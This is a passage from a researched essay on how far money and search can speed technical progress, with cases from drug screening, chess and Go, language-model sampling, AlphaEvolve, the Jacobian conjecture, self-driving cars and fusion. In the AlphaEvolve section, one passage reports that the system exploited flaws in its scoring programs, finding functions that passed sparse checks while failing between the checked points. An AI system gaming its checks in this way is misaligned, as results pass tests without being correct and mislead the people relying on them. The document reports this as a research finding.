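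Fort and colleagues find that patents per research dollar have risen since the late 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with this account. Kortum also acknowledges that his model leaves out general knowledge, which could shift the distribution from which researchers draw. Haber's use of high pressure had this effect because it turned otherwise worthless materials into useful catalysts.

### Running several projects at once

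Most research projects are too expensive to repeat a million times, but funders can still try several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project, for example, built plants for three ways of separating uranium. Nelson (1959) analysed this strategy for the American air force in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, and developed the argument in a 1961 article. He found the case for parallel projects clearest when a funder wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. If a prototype costs $10 million and the system $1 billion, ten prototypes cost a tenth as much as the system.

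Suppose ten approaches each have an independent 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 89 per cent. But the approaches may share a mistaken assumption. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that all ten must fail for this reason, and that otherwise each has an independent 40 per cent chance of working. Each approach still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 50 per cent. Funding another hundred approaches that rely on the same assumption would hardly raise it.

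Competing companies may also run too many similar projects. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* accepts that some duplication is worthwhile because it makes success more likely, but uses a simple probability model to argue that rivals can duplicate too much research.

Parallel work saves little time when each trial depends on the result of the last. If a team needs ten rounds of prototypes and each round takes two years, the work takes twenty years, unless building more versions in each round lets the team skip some.

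### What happens when the test is poor

Drug companies have run some of the largest searches in any industry, with disappointing results. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of testing collections of molecules against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and other colleagues named this decline Eroom's law in 2012, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law.

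Scannell and Bosley suspect the tests are to blame. A company can't try a million molecules on patients, so it tries them on proteins, cells and animals and hopes the results carry over to people. Scannell and Bosley measure how well a test predicts by the correlation between its results and the final outcome, which is one for a perfect test and zero for a useless one.

If test scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution, the expected quality of the top-scoring candidate is its expected score multiplied by the correlation between scores and quality. The table gives the results, with both score and quality measured in standard deviations above the average candidate.

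| Candidates tested | Perfect test | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

A company that tests a million candidates with a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the candidates' true quality does slightly worse than one that tests a hundred with a perfect test. In a search of a million candidates, raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 improves the result about as much as expanding the search to nearly a billion.

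Scannell and Bosley used a more detailed model to calculate how often a candidate that passes the tests would really succeed. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many candidates. They think most people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 small or be unable to measure it. When the correlation was very low, even increasing the number of candidates by several orders of magnitude made almost no difference.

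They suggest that the industry's tests have got worse on average because companies stop needing the good ones. Once a reliable animal model has led to effective drugs for a disease, companies move on to diseases that have no reliable model. This is a hypothesis, because companies seldom know the correlations. New drugs also have to compete with a growing number of effective older drugs, which would reduce approvals even if the tests had stayed the same. But the calculation holds whatever caused the decline, so a forecaster should find out how well a field's tests predict success before counting how many tests the field can afford.

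### Chess and Go

Chess suits brute force well because a computer can try millions of moves a second in its memory. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, four for each side, leads to about 2 × 10^12 positions. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could evaluate about 200 million positions a second. It would have needed about three hours to examine all the positions in that eight-move search.

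Programmers avoid most of this work with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it stops examining replies to that move. In the ideal case, it evaluates only about 3 million positions, which would have taken Deep Blue less than a fiftieth of a second. The idea could therefore replace up to 750,000 times more hardware, or nearly forty years of progress if computers double in speed every two years. Real programs save less, because the ideal case requires examining the best moves first, and that takes some knowledge of chess.

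Deep Blue needed a good deal of human chess knowledge. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, notes that it judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own side's pawn if the pawn might soon make a capture and clear the file. Deep Blue's developers thought this feature was critical in the second game against Kasparov.

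In Go, players have about 250 moves to choose from, and programmers never managed to write good rules for judging a position. Faster computers alone did not solve this. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of neural networks that had learned, from human games and games against itself, to pick out promising moves and estimate who was winning. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess and Go entirely by playing against itself. AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, so better judgement had replaced much of the search. Once DeepMind's researchers had found a way for a program to learn that judgement, they could improve it by spending more on computing.

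### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from such cases that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. He argues that researchers build in what they know because it helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and someone eventually overtakes them with search or learning on a much larger scale. Besides chess and Go, he cites speech recognition, where statistical methods outperformed systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and computer vision, where neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes.

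AI has needed new ideas as well as more computing power. Search, learning, alpha-beta pruning and learning by self-play were all ideas. Sutton doesn't deny this. In his essay, he advises researchers on which ideas to look for, namely methods that can discover things, rather than ways to build in their own discoveries.

Nielsen's main complaint is that Sutton says these methods win "ultimately", which could mean in five years or a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He also gives the counterexample of factoring, or finding which smaller numbers multiply to give a large one, where better algorithms have contributed far more than faster chips. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher, who thinks the lesson applies best where people know little about the subject or can't easily express what they know in mathematics. An essay on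 Econlib argues that people still supply insight, but now use it to steer large learning systems rather than write down the rules of intelligence.

Even if Sutton is right, his argument depends on decades of falling computer prices. If the price of computing halves every two years, quadrupling a budget buys only what the old budget would buy four years later. Sutton says search succeeded in Go about twenty years after it did in chess. At that rate, the price would have fallen about a thousandfold in between. A funding surge in 1997 might have shortened the wait by a few years, but only if researchers had also found the learning methods sooner.

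### Sampling from language models

Language models can produce thousands of candidate programs or proofs cheaply, which makes search practical for problems where random guessing would be hopeless. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps by having models attempt the same problems repeatedly. On a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 per cent in a single attempt. With 250 attempts at each fault, it fixed 56 per cent, while the best system of the time fixed 43 per cent in one attempt.

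The gain was large, but if all the faults had been equally hard, with a 15.9 per cent chance of a fix on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Since 44 per cent remained, the model must have had very little chance on many of those, and perhaps none on some. On a set of programming-contest problems, 10,000 attempts raised the share that a small model called Gemma-2B solved from 0.02 to 7.1 per cent. Models in the Pythia family solved none, and Brown and colleagues suspect this is because their training included less computer code.

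In these cases, automatic tests could pick out the attempts that worked. Brown and colleagues also used mathematics problems for which the model had no such test. With 100 attempts at each problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9 per cent of them, and with 10,000 attempts, to 98.44 per cent. But when the researchers chose one answer per problem, by majority vote or by having another model score the attempts, the share they got right rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent. Current models solve far more of these problems at the first attempt, but a search on harder problems still needs a way to recognise success.

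### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind (2025) turned this kind of sampling into a more organised search with its AlphaEvolve system. A user supplies a simple starting program and a second program that scores the results. A language model proposes changes to the programs that have scored best so far, and the system runs and scores the new versions, then repeats. In mathematics, the evolving programs are usually search programs themselves. Each might get 100 seconds to find the best object it can, so a single call to the language model can start a search through millions of candidates.

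DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. The white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, reports a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needs 49. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets the next improvement as a challenge, but warns that somebody might achieve it through more computing rather than mathematical insight. AlphaEvolve also found a way to save 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*.

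Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, studied what made AlphaEvolve's search succeed on a wider set of 67 problems. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples from better language models, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, had used millions from a small one. Spending more to run the search in parallel also made it faster, but raised the cost of each discovery. With 20 processes at once, AlphaEvolve beat the best published result on a test problem much sooner than with two, but it made more calls to the language model in total.

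Human advice had a large effect on AlphaEvolve's results. On one problem, about sets of points in a finite plane, its first constructions fell well short of the best known. When Georgiev and colleagues told it what size was possible, without explaining how to build such a construction, it improved at once and eventually found several constructions close to the best known. Experts in a problem always got much better results than other users.

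The search also exploited mistakes in the scoring programs. For example, if a program tested whether a function was positive by checking only a limited number of points, AlphaEvolve might find a function that was negative between those points. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the system was very good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to try, but was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new insight.

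Other groups have since built systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. To test whether such elaborate systems are necessary, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods, spending $20 per problem on each. The first method, which asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best one, did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems. The second, which showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, did at least as well on six.

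How people framed the problem mattered more. AlphaEvolve and the three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested had all lowered one mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions and was easier. With the same $20, all three methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as the first. In this example, a larger budget would have done little until somebody changed the set of candidates.

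Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four such systems. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code the system added were exact copies of lines it had deleted. The most common kind of change was adjusting a number, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to improve its score. Pelleriti and colleagues also took 15 programs from partway through runs on mathematical problems and used a standard optimisation method to adjust their numbers, with only 24 tests per program. In 13 cases, the result equalled or beat the full run's best result.

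Studies differ on how much human work these searches require. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions. The difference may depend on the type of problem, since a mathematician who wants to pack circles into a square already knows how to score the answer. A forecaster should include the time needed to design a good test, because a funding surge can pay for more trials more easily than it can shorten the design work.

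### The Jacobian conjecture

An AI discovery from July 2026 is harder to explain as a large search. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. According to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture, such a map must be reversible everywhere if it is reversible near every point. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three variables in a social media post quoted in the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

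Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample, a polynomial map, is extremely quick to check. A reader calculates one determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and confirms that the map sends three different points to the same place. But Tao considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have found the map by brute force. For a map of this kind, 1,329 coefficients in the determinant have to vanish, while the three polynomials that make up the map have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

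The finished map is surprisingly simple, with 16 terms and whole-number coefficients no larger than 12. Yet even somebody who knew which terms to use would face about 2 × 10^22 combinations if they tried every whole number from −12 to 12 for each coefficient. A computer that tested a billion a second would need about 700,000 years to test them all.

Mathematicians have since found a geometric explanation, which Tao retells. It uses the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Most cubics split into three linear factors, and any of the three could have been the original linear polynomial, so the multiplication can't be undone in a unique way. But if the linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common and are scaled in a standard way, it remains clear which factor was which after a small change to the cubic. The multiplication is therefore reversible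 locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires. The multiplication involves too many variables, so Tao restricts it to a three-dimensional slice. There are only three essentially different slices, and one of them gives the counterexample, so a mathematician who already had the idea of using multiplication would have had three cases to check.

This explanation came after the discovery, so it doesn't show how Fable reached the map. The model may have made many attempts, but random trials would almost certainly have missed the result, so the number of attempts alone explains it poorly. Fable probably narrowed the search by recognising some useful structure, which is what people usually mean by having an idea.

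Money can buy some insight indirectly if a company pays for the computing and data to train a model that proposes much better candidates than chance would. If the model raises the share of successful candidates from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the search needs a million times fewer trials. A forecaster who assumes random candidates may therefore greatly overestimate the cost of the search. In fields where AI models can propose candidates, the estimate should be based on recent models' success rates on similar problems.

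Those success rates have to include failures, because AI attempts on famous conjectures make news only when they succeed. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of solving each of a thousand open problems. It has a 63 per cent chance of solving at least one, but a funder who needs a particular problem solved still has only one chance in a thousand.

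## Applying the checks to self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good case on which to try the five checks because investors put tens of billions of dollars into them within a few years, and companies then missed most of the dates they had promised. The goal is a car that carries passengers through ordinary city traffic with no human driver and crashes less often than people do. Unlike a chatbot, a driverless car can't earn money while it still makes frequent mistakes, so companies had little to sell until they had solved nearly every part of the problem.

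### Spending and missed dates

DARPA's self-driving vehicle of the 1980s had barely left a test road. In 2004 the agency offered $1 million to any team whose car could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert. The best entry drove a little over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six completed a mock city course with other traffic. Google hired several engineers from the leading teams and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

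Investment took off around 2016. Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* lists more than 160 deals from August 2014 to June 2017, worth nearly $80 billion. This is the best-documented total for the early surge, but it greatly overstates the money that went into research. More than half of it was Qualcomm's $47 billion deal for the chipmaker NXP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years* (2017). Qualcomm abandoned that deal in 2018. Another $15.3 billion was Intel's purchase of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and that money went to Mobileye's shareholders. The remaining deals come to less than $20 billion.

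The most useful figure for spending on the technology itself is about $75 billion by October 2022. *Driverless Car Development Taking Longer Than Anticipated*, a Bloomberg article in Transport Topics, gives this total without a breakdown. Another Bloomberg article, quoted in Hot Air (2022), attributes an estimate of about $100 billion to McKinsey. McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* gives $231 billion between 2010 and 2025, but for a much broader category of companies.

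In *Moving forward*, West (2016) expected driverless cars to reach the market by 2021. Around the same time, several carmakers told journalists that they would offer self-driving cars by the 2021 or 2022 model year, according to The Detroit Bureau. Fortune (2022) reported that by October 2022, 14 companies in the field had lost an average of 81 per cent of their market value since going public. Don Burnette, head of the driverless trucking company Kodiak, told Bloomberg that removing the safety driver was "a couple years out" and admitted, "It seems like we always say this."

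Waymo met West's date in a narrow sense. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, a safety institute that American insurers fund. But the service covered only some of the suburbs, and nobody could buy the car.

### Five sub-problems

The first check is whether anyone knew a route. A forecaster in 2016 would have found that theory allowed one, since people drive with two eyes and a brain, although that shows only that driving is possible, not how to automate it. Google had also demonstrated much of the route at small scale. By the end of 2015, its test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles with trained operators ready to take over. The costed plan was weak, because companies announced model years without explaining how they would deal with rare events or prove that the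 cars were safe.

| Sub-problem | What money bought | What new methods added | Where the methods came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Better and cheaper sensors, detailed maps | Spinning laser scanners, neural networks that recognise objects | Scanners from inside the field, networks from general machine learning |
| Predicting other road users | Records of real driving | Transformers, the networks behind language models | General machine learning |
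| Rare events | Miles, simulation, remote staff | Networks that generalise better from examples | Mostly general machine learning |
| Proof of safety | Miles without a driver | Fairer comparisons with human drivers, reconstructed crashes | Inside the field |
| Cost per vehicle | Factories and larger orders | Little that was essential | Car and electronics industries |

Sensing needed both money and ideas. David Hall, an engineer who had entered the desert race, built a spinning scanner with 64 lasers, and most of the cars that finished in 2007 carried one. It cost about $75,000. In 2017 Waymo reported that its own engineering had cut the cost of such a sensor by about 90 per cent. The neural networks that label what the sensors detect came from researchers who worked mostly on sorting ordinary photographs and made their big advance in 2012.

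Engineers found it harder to predict what people would do. Brookings describes a Google car in Austin that couldn't interpret a cyclist rocking back and forth at a red light, and Volvo engineers in Australia who struggled to predict how kangaroos would bound. Waymo's researchers now treat traffic somewhat like a conversation, in which each road user's next movement depends on what the others have just done. They took this approach from language models. Some companies go further and train one network to drive directly from camera images.

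More money helps engineers deal with rare events mainly because a bigger fleet encounters them more often. Suppose a situation comes up once in ten million miles. At the pace of Google's early testing, engineers would have waited more than forty years to see it. Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week by March 2026, so its engineers would see it about every two and a half weeks.

Seeing a problem doesn't guarantee a quick fix, however. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past closed ramps into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo had changed its software in November 2025 to stop cars from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. A year later American regulators opened an inquiry into that fix because most of the incidents reported to them had happened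 after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

The cost of a ride depends on how operators use the cars as well as on what they pay for them. In California, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The company therefore drove 1.9 miles for each mile with a passenger, up from 1.7 in the previous quarter. Waymo is also introducing a van called the Ojai, which opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Ford's chief executive complained in 2022 that after more than $100 billion of investment nobody had defined "a profitable business model at scale" (Huge, *Can Self-Driving Be Self-Sustaining?*). More cars and more riders should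 help, but they haven't settled whether the business can be profitable at scale.

### Progress came after the money

For the second check, a forecaster compares progress with past spending. The answer for self-driving cars changed completely between 2022 and 2026.

Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a driver in February 2023. By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, according to Waymo's safety data, so it had doubled about every five months on average. Growth has slowed. The total was a little over 220 million at the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), and at the next quarter's growth rate it would double in about ten months.

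Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In September 2026 it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, 50 per cent more than a year earlier but only 8 per cent above the April peak. Hubbard links a summer dip to a pause of more than two months in freeway driving. Waymo was serving 14 cities by then, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It doesn't publish the size of its fleets. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, uses a Bloomberg estimate to suggest that Waymo may be giving about 4 million rides a month nationwide.

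Companies such as Baidu run large driverless services in China, but Waymo is the easiest to judge because it publishes its mileage, which American law doesn't require. The IIHS researchers used this mileage to independently compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco, they had only 35 per cent fewer counted crashes, and in Austin they had 4 per cent more, though they drove few miles there.

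Waymo's own comparison covers all 271.3 million miles and gives similar results. The company's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of 58). Waymo used much the same method in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

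These comparisons leave out freeways and heavy snow, and the cars drive only on roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human drivers include drunk and distracted people, and many have older cars. The age of the cars doesn't seem to explain much of the difference, since in a study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. Within these limits, Waymo has reached the goal.

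McKinsey dates the peak of investment in all new transport technology to the end of 2021, and Waymo drove nearly all its driverless miles after that. A forecaster comparing spending with results in 2022 would have estimated an elasticity close to zero, and one doing so in 2026 would have estimated a much higher one. Neither could be confident, because one surge with one successful operator is a very small sample. Miles also measure how widely a company uses its cars rather than how well they drive. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed at about 82 per cent through Waymo's last three updates, while the company has moved into new areas.

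### What the surge paid for

Much of the money paid for duplicated work. Brookings cites a count of 263 young companies working on parts of the problem, and the largest carmakers had their own programmes. Rivals didn't share their driving records or software, so each had to collect and build its own. Duplication on this scale suggests a low λ. Several well-funded companies closed when their backers lost patience or an accident damaged public trust in them, and much of their work was lost.

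Money could also buy test miles, though not instantly. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how many miles a fleet would need to prove itself. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death and C is the confidence required, the number of miles a fleet must drive without any deaths is

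n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

A confidence level of 95 per cent gives ln(0.05), which is about −3.00. R is 1 − 0.0000000109, so ln(R) is about −0.0000000109. Dividing the first by the second gives 275 million miles. At this confidence level, the answer for any rare event is close to three divided by its rate.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Google's 55 cars at the time would have taken 23 years. The table extends the calculation to fleets that have deaths, and compares the 100-car fleet's pace with Waymo's recent pace of about 200 million miles a year.

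| What the fleet has to show | Miles needed | 100 cars | Waymo's 2026 pace | Four times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than 1.09, with no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.4 years | 4 months |
| No worse than 1.09, with one death | 435 million | 20 years | 2.2 years | 6 to 7 months |
| No worse than 1.09, with two deaths | 580 million | 26 years | 2.9 years | 9 months |
| The death rate to within 20 per cent, if it is about 1.09 | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 44 years | 11 years |

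Proof of safety is therefore an input that money can buy, but getting it takes thousands of cars, and a company can't responsibly put that many on the road without some other evidence that they're safe. Waymo got that evidence sooner from injury data. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same formula, a fleet would have to drive about 4 million miles without an injury to show that it causes fewer injuries per mile than human drivers.

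Waymo passed 275 million driverless miles in July 2026 but can't claim to have met the first condition in the table. In January 2025 a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo doesn't seem to have caused either death, but the human death rate also includes deaths regardless of fault. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical test of deaths.

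The no-deaths condition is also very strict. A fleet with a true death rate one-fifth of the human rate would still have a 45 per cent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles are in the crash. A driverless fleet's rate in mixed traffic includes the whole death but not the other driver's miles, so the comparison makes the fleet look worse than it is.

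The calculation also holds only if the car and the way people use it stay the same, as the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a remark quoted by Derek Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo keeps updating its software and adding cities, so miles from 2023 are weaker evidence about the cars of 2026. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods besides test driving. Waymo, for example, has reconstructed past fatal crashes in simulation. In a set of crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

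### Scaling curves for driving models

A forecaster in 2016 had no scaling law for driving to consult. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo have since published one in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). They had data from 447,000 hours, or 5.6 million miles, of driving by the company's safety drivers. Their models used five seconds of traffic to predict how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

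They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using seven compute budgets that spanned slightly more than a hundredfold range. Loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.63 and the best number of training examples as compute to the power 0.44, so with ten times the compute, the best model is about 4.3 times as big and trains on 2.8 times as many examples. At the same compute, the best driving model has only about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model and needs far more data. The smaller size suits a car, which has to run the model on board, and the need for data makes driving records especially worth buying. Records of other road users also help, with ten miles of observing them worth two to three miles of a safety driver's own driving.

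Baniodeh and colleagues then had the models drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car caused a collision or covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Models trained with more compute failed less often. This matters because earlier researchers had often found that models that predicted traffic better didn't drive better.

The curves have serious limits as evidence about road safety. Their hundredfold range is short compared with the eight orders of magnitude that Kaplan and colleagues covered for language models, and Baniodeh and colleagues say it is too short to establish a power law for driving performance. The loss curve also bends, and a curve with a floor fits it much better than one without. Baniodeh and colleagues don't know whether the floor reflects traffic that nobody could predict or just their limited data and simplified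 inputs. The models were given the positions of other road users and didn't have to detect them, so the study doesn't cover sensing. Its "failures" include timid driving as well as collisions. Waymo's cars have a crash with serious injuries about once in 90 million miles, which is 16 times the distance in the whole dataset, so scaling curves for everyday driving can't show how often such crashes will happen.

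Other groups' results are mixed. Baniodeh and colleagues describe one study in which performance improved as a power law with the amount of driving data, and examples of unusual situations helped most. In another, the largest models began to memorise their training data, and the researchers warned against scaling beyond a certain point.

### Search helps only inside the model

The answer to the fifth check is mostly no. Engineers can't find a safe driver by trying a million programs on public roads, because testing for rare failures there is slow and can kill people. Simulated trials are cheap, but as in drug discovery, their value depends on how well they predict real outcomes, in this case crashes.

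Search does work on a smaller scale. In the Waymo simulations, the model proposed 128 paths every tenth of a second, and a simple rule picked one. In a separate prediction test, drawing more samples made a small model as good as a larger one, but only up to a point. Search helps only if the model has already learned how people drive.

### Did the money come too early?

Investors may have funded self-driving cars before researchers had the methods to make them work. Or the field may have been input-limited all along, and the companies announced dates that were far too early.

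The timing partly supports the idea that methods were missing. Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer in 2017, after the funding surge had begun, and in 2022 and 2023 Waymo published work on using it to predict traffic. None of the money invested in self-driving cars paid for the invention. Many companies also spent heavily and never ran a driverless service, as one would expect if they lacked a method. In October 2022, Fortune described a recent Bloomberg argument that the technology would stay in endless testing until a new computing breakthrough.

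But Waymo was already running without drivers when Bloomberg made that argument, and it announced its millionth driverless mile four months later. It had opened in Phoenix two years before its researchers published their main transformer models for traffic, so the cars could handle quiet suburbs without those models, unless Waymo was using them long before publication, which is possible. The missed dates are weak evidence either way, because Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic already implied in 2016 that nobody could show by 2021, through test driving, that even a perfect car was safer than human drivers.

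A direct test would be to train a system with the methods of 2016 on today's data and computers and see how well it drives. If it came close to the current system, the field mainly needed inputs. Baniodeh and colleagues varied the size of a single modern design, so their study can't settle this. A dated record of how often the cars needed help would also show whether performance jumped when a new method arrived or improved steadily as the cars drove more miles.

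On present evidence, the answer probably differs by sub-problem. Sensing and prediction needed methods from general machine learning, which arrived between about 2012 and the early 2020s regardless of what car companies spent. Proving safety and cutting costs have mostly required miles driven, factories and time. The 2016 surge therefore came early for some sub-problems. By 2022 the field seems to have been largely input-limited, but many investors were then giving up on it.

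Self-driving cars may still lack a method for handling rare events. Waymo's cars in California stopped for help from remote staff 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. Two quarters are too few to show a trend, and a company entering new areas will meet new difficulties. But if the rate stays the same over the next billion miles, more driving by itself probably won't remove the need for human help.

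## Applying the checks to fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and physicists have been trying to generate power from it since the 1950s. One of their two targets is a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms, that yields more energy than it absorbs. The other is a power station that sells electricity. For a pilot station, the National Academies' *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid* (2021) sets a measurable goal of at least 50 megawatts (MW) of electricity beyond what the plant itself uses.

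A laser laboratory reached the first target in 2022, and tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold plasma in magnetic fields, may reach it in 2027. Reaching the second target still depends on solving several problems for which nobody has a full plan.

### The Lawson criterion

Most designs fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A fifth of the energy goes to a helium nucleus, which stays in the plasma and heats it. The rest goes to a neutron, which escapes. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how dense, hot and well insulated a plasma must be for fusion to replace the heat the plasma loses.

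In each cubic metre, fusion produces power of (n²/4) × ⟨σv⟩ × E, and the plasma loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ. Here n is the density of nuclei, T the temperature in units of energy, E the energy from one reaction and ⟨σv⟩ a measure of how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature. The confinement time, τ, is the plasma's heat divided by the rate at which it loses heat. The gain, Q, is fusion power divided by the heating power supplied from outside. When heating balances losses,

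n × T × τ = 12T² / (⟨σv⟩ × E × (1/5 + 1/Q))

The left-hand side is the *triple product*. At a fixed temperature, a gain of 10 requires four times the triple product that a gain of 1 does, and a plasma that needs no outside heating requires six times the triple product that a gain of 1 does. (This ignores the energy that the plasma radiates as light and X-rays.) A longer confinement time can make up for a lower density, and vice versa, but a higher temperature can't make up for either, because temperature also appears on the right-hand side.

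Wurzel and Hsu compiled these quantities for decades of experiments in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021) and updated the record in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). The table shows some of the tokamaks they included. One keV is about 12 million degrees Celsius.

| Tokamak | Year | Density (per m³) | Temperature (keV) | Confinement time (seconds) | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
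|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10^16 |
| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| JET, Britain | 1991 | 4.1 × 10^19 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 6.1 × 10^20 |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 6.6 × 10^19 | 43 | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10^20 |
| SPARC, United States | planned | 4 × 10^20 | 20 | 0.77 | 6.2 × 10^21 |
| ITER, France | planned | 1 × 10^20 | 20 | 3.7 | 7.4 × 10^21 |

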